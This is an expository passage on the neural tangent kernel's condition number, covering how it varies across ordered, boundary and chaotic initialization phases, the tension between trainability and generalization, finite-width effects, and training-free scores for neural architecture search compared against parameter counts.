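The condition number can also be large because the gradients differ greatly in length. For the small network with two layers of two neurons, the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) give kernel values of 453 and 16 on the diagonal and 28 elsewhere. The eigenvalues are about 455 and 14, so κ is 32. The two gradients point in quite different directions, and κ would be only about 2 if they were equally long. But the output is much more sensitive to the weights at (2, 1), so the learning rate has to be low for that example, which makes it too low for the other.

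### How the condition number changes with depth

Xiao and colleagues calculated K for very wide networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh and erf. In a deep network, the diagonal entries of K are all close to one value, a, and the other entries are all close to another value, b. K then has one eigenvalue of a + (s − 1)b, and the rest are a − b. The table shows what happens as the depth L grows, with q* and χ₁ defined as in the correlation theory.

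| Phase | Diagonal a | Other entries b | Condition number κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered (χ₁ below 1) | tends to q*/(1 − χ₁) | tends to the same value | grows like χ₁^(−L)/L |
| Boundary (χ₁ = 1) | about Lq* | about Lq*/3 | tends to (s + 2)/2 |
| Chaotic (χ₁ above 1) | grows like χ₁^L | tends to a finite value | tends to 1 |

In the ordered phase, the gradients for different examples become identical, as in the two-example case with c close to 1. For the erf network with σ_w² = 1, going from 20 to 40 layers multiplies κ by about 35. At the boundary, κ is about 501 for 1,000 training examples, however deep the network is, so about 2,300 steps reduce the slowest errors a hundredfold. For ReLU with He initialization, the limit of κ for s training examples is (s + 3)/3, or about 334 when s = 1,000.

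The limit at the boundary is surprising because the signals from different inputs still merge there, but Xiao and colleagues' recursion for the kernel explains it. Every layer contributes to the kernel, and its contribution for two inputs depends on how similar their signals and their gradients are at that layer. The signals are almost identical in most layers, but the gradients become less alike as they pass backward. Their correlation at layer l is only about (l/L)², which averages 1/3 over all layers. (For ReLU, the exponent is 3 and the average is 1/4.) The weights of the early layers can therefore still move the two outputs apart. This is consistent with the tanh networks of Bassi and colleagues, which were initialized at the boundary and gave almost constant predictions at first, but learned quickly.

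The kernel does not fully explain the 6ξ_c rule for trainable depth. In the ordered phase, κ grows by a factor of roughly e every ξ_c layers, so training for 70 times as long should add about four correlation depths to the trainable depth. However, Schoenholz and colleagues found much the same limit after 14,000 steps as after 200. Their networks were only 300 units wide and their learning rates were chosen by search, so the infinite-width calculation may not describe these networks closely.

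The highest usable learning rate also depends on the phase. Since it is proportional to 1/λ_max, it stays roughly constant with depth in the ordered phase, falls as 1/L at the boundary and exponentially in the chaotic phase. Xiao and colleagues tested this on fully connected networks of depth 10. As they varied the weight scale, the learning rate at which training failed stayed at a fixed multiple of 1/λ_max, as the theory predicts.

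### Fitting the data without generalizing

By its condition number, the chaotic phase is the best place to train. For the erf network with σ_w² = 3 and 1,000 examples, the formulas give a κ of about 3 at 20 layers and 1.01 at 40. But the kernel also determines what a very wide network predicts for a new input x after training. Averaged over random initializations, the prediction is

Σ_i Σ_j Θ(x, x_i) · (K⁻¹)_ij · y_j.

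In a deep chaotic network, K is close to a huge multiple of the identity matrix, so fitting one example hardly affects any other. The values Θ(x, x_i) are comparatively tiny and almost the same for every training example, so the prediction at x is close to a tiny multiple of the sum of the labels, which is zero if the labels average zero. Xiao and colleagues compare such networks to hash functions, which assign unrelated values to similar inputs.

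This happens at fairly small depths. In the erf network with σ_w² = 3, the part of the prediction that depends on the input shrinks by a factor of about e every 2.2 layers, apart from a slowly growing factor. At the boundary, it shrinks only as 1/L. In the ordered phase, it does not vanish, so a deep ordered network could generalize if one could train it.

Xiao and colleagues tested the prediction on convolutional networks without pooling, whose kernels at large depth are essentially the same as those of fully connected networks. They trained these networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 400 combinations of depth and weight scale, with each learning rate set to a tenth of its theoretical limit. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached 100 percent training accuracy but only about 10 percent test accuracy, the level of guessing. In the ordered phase, training accuracy declined with depth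 while generalization improved.

They conclude that trainability and generalization conflict, at least in very wide and deep networks, so a low κ is desirable only up to a point. For example, average pooling, which many image classifiers use before the output layer, multiplies κ at the boundary by roughly the number of pixels it averages, but it lets chaotic networks generalize at somewhat greater depths.

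A good condition number can also be misleading about training. Xiao and colleagues calculate that one dropout layer just before the output keeps κ finite in the ordered phase, because it raises the diagonal of K. With 1 percent dropout in the erf network with σ_w² = 1, κ converges to about 100 times the number of examples. However, the calculation fixes the set of dropped neurons for each example, while standard dropout draws a new set at every step. The higher diagonal therefore does not carry over between steps, and the real benefit is probably much smaller.

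### Networks of ordinary width

In a network of ordinary width, the kernel differs between random initializations and changes during training. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2020) measured both effects in fully connected ReLU and tanh networks.

They first compared 200 random initializations for each setting, at widths from 50 to 500. In the ordered phase, the kernel was nearly the same across initializations at every depth. In the chaotic phase, its relative variation grew exponentially with L/n, the ratio of depth to width. At the boundary, its standard deviation was smaller than its mean but not negligible. Hanin and Nica had earlier proved exponential growth with L/n for ReLU networks at He initialization. The same ratio governs the fluctuations in signal size in narrow networks.

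Seleznova and Kutyniok then trained networks of width 256 on 128 MNIST images for up to 100,000 steps. The kernel barely changed in the ordered phase, but most ordered networks with 20 layers could not reach a low training loss. In the chaotic phase, networks stayed trainable at greater depths, but their kernels changed a lot, and deeper networks' kernels changed more. For deep networks, the theory was therefore most accurate in the ordered phase, where training usually failed.

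The comparison may exaggerate the difference in trainability, because all the networks used the same learning rate of 0.00001. This rate had to be low enough for the chaotic networks, whose largest eigenvalues are huge. The ordered networks could probably have used a much higher rate, but that would not have removed the exponential growth of κ.

A network with a fixed kernel behaves like a fixed set of features with adjustable coefficients, whereas ordinary networks learn new features from the data. A changing kernel is therefore more than an inaccuracy in the theory. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that in the infinite-width theory, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects how its outputs evolve. *Kernel Reboot* (2026) notes that the infinite-width kernel can perform much worse than finite networks because it cannot learn features.

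Theorists can partly correct for the effects of finite width. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) uses diagrams from particle physics to calculate corrections of order 1/n for fully connected networks of width n. These corrections account for the kernel's randomness, its change during training and some feature learning. They are most useful when n is large, and even with them, the initial condition number does not predict training time exactly.

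*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) examined the kernel's predictions for optimizing networks, estimating uncertainty and learning tasks in sequence. The infinite-width results did not carry over to practical architectures of realistic width in any of these areas.

One can still compute K for any particular network at any point in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this matrix, not its infinite-width limit, directly controls how the training error falls on a given dataset. The condition number of K at initialization therefore describes the first training steps correctly if they are small, but it becomes less informative as the features change.

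### Scores for architecture search

Neural architecture search is the automatic search for a good network design. Training every candidate takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for scores that can rank untrained networks. Several methods use separate scores for expressivity and trainability.

*Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (Chen, Gong and Wang, 2021) introduced one such method, TE-NAS. It scores trainability by the condition number κ at He initialization, where lower is better. It scores expressivity by the number of linear regions, which it estimates by counting the different activation patterns that a set of inputs produces. This count cannot exceed the number of inputs, so it shows whether the network separates those inputs, not how many regions the network has in total.

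They tested the scores on NAS-Bench-201, a collection of 15,625 convolutional networks with known accuracies after training. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that they put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Kendall's tau with test accuracy was −0.42 for κ and 0.5 for the region count. If ties are ignored, ranking networks from low to high κ put about 71 percent of pairs in the correct order, and ranking them from high to low region count put about 75 percent in the correct order.

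Networks chosen by either score contain many 3 × 3 convolutions, but the region count also favors 1 × 1 convolutions, while κ favors skip connections, which help gradients pass through. TE-NAS adds a network's ranks on the two scores with equal weight. It starts with a large network that contains every possible operation and repeatedly removes the least important ones. The search took half an hour on a single graphics card for CIFAR-10 and four hours for ImageNet.

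The extended version, *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics*, reports a stronger correlation, −0.59, between κ and both training and test accuracy. The region count followed training accuracy more closely than test accuracy, so the paper adds a third score for generalization, based on the kernel's predictions for new data.

*Neural Architecture Search without Training* (Mellor, Turner and colleagues, 2020) scores untrained ReLU networks using only their activation patterns. The method passes a batch of images through a network and writes each image's pattern as a string of ones and zeros. For each pair of images, it counts the neurons in the same state for both. These counts form a matrix, and the score is the logarithm of its determinant.

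In the small network, the input (2, 1) has the pattern 1111 and (1, 2) has 0101. They agree in two of four places, so the matrix has 4 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere. Its determinant is 12 and the score is 2.48. Two identical patterns would give a determinant of 0 and a score of minus infinity, while two opposite patterns would give a determinant of 16 and a score of 2.77. The idea behind the score is that a network will struggle to separate images with similar patterns.

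The score also depends on the size of the network. If the number of neurons doubles and the share of agreements stays the same, every entry of the matrix doubles. With 128 images, this adds 128 · ln 2, or about 89, to the score. Most scores on NAS-Bench-201 were between 1,300 and 1,700, so the number of neurons could account for part of the ranking.

Kendall's tau between the score and validation accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.61 on NAS-Bench-201, depending on the dataset. It was only 0.29 on NAS-Bench-101, another collection of convolutional networks, and 0.22 on one of the other design spaces. Replacing the images with random noise made little difference, so the score mostly reflects the architecture rather than the data. Mellor and colleagues tracked the score while training ten accurate networks. It rose sharply in the first few epochs and then leveled off, while the ranking of the networks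 stayed about the same.

These correlations are mostly with test or validation accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of trainability because it can differ greatly from training accuracy, as it does in Xiao and colleagues' chaotic networks. The correlation of κ with training accuracy is more relevant, but it was measured across convolutional networks that differ in their operations, not across fully connected networks that differ in depth and weight scale.

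### Comparison with counting parameters

A useful score should at least do better than preferring networks with more parameters. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares many scores with this baseline, rerunning most of them under one protocol. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each score and accuracy, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. AZ-NAS combines scores for expressivity, trainability and two other properties. TransNAS-Bench-101 covers several image tasks, and the networks in NATS-Bench's size space differ only in layer width.

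| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | NATS-Bench, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| TE-NAS | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Mellor and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

TE-NAS did worse than the number of parameters on all four collections. Mellor and colleagues' score did slightly better than the number of parameters on NAS-Bench-201, but not on the others. For TransNAS-Bench-101, the figures for their score and the number of parameters come from an earlier benchmark. TE-NAS's low result in the size space is unsurprising because the condition number of a very wide network does not depend on its width.

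AZ-NAS beat parameter count on three of the four collections, so measurements on untrained networks contain information beyond network size. But AZ-NAS is a combined score, so its success does not show how much its trainability component contributes.

The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) argues that scores such as the condition number κ mainly help to discard pathological networks with low performance, not to find the best one, so a rough estimate from a few examples is enough. This fits the theory, in which a very large κ predicts slow training but a small κ does not guarantee good results.

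A little training can be much more informative than scores computed at initialization. Yang and colleagues trained a sample of the networks for a few epochs, using about 1 percent of the computation needed to train all the candidates fully. Correcting a ranking based on five initial scores with these early results raised the correlation in the size space from 0.75 to 0.89. The difference was larger for a collection of recurrent language models, where the best initial score reached a correlation of only 0.31. Ranking the same kind of networks by their validation loss after eight epochs gave about 0.92.
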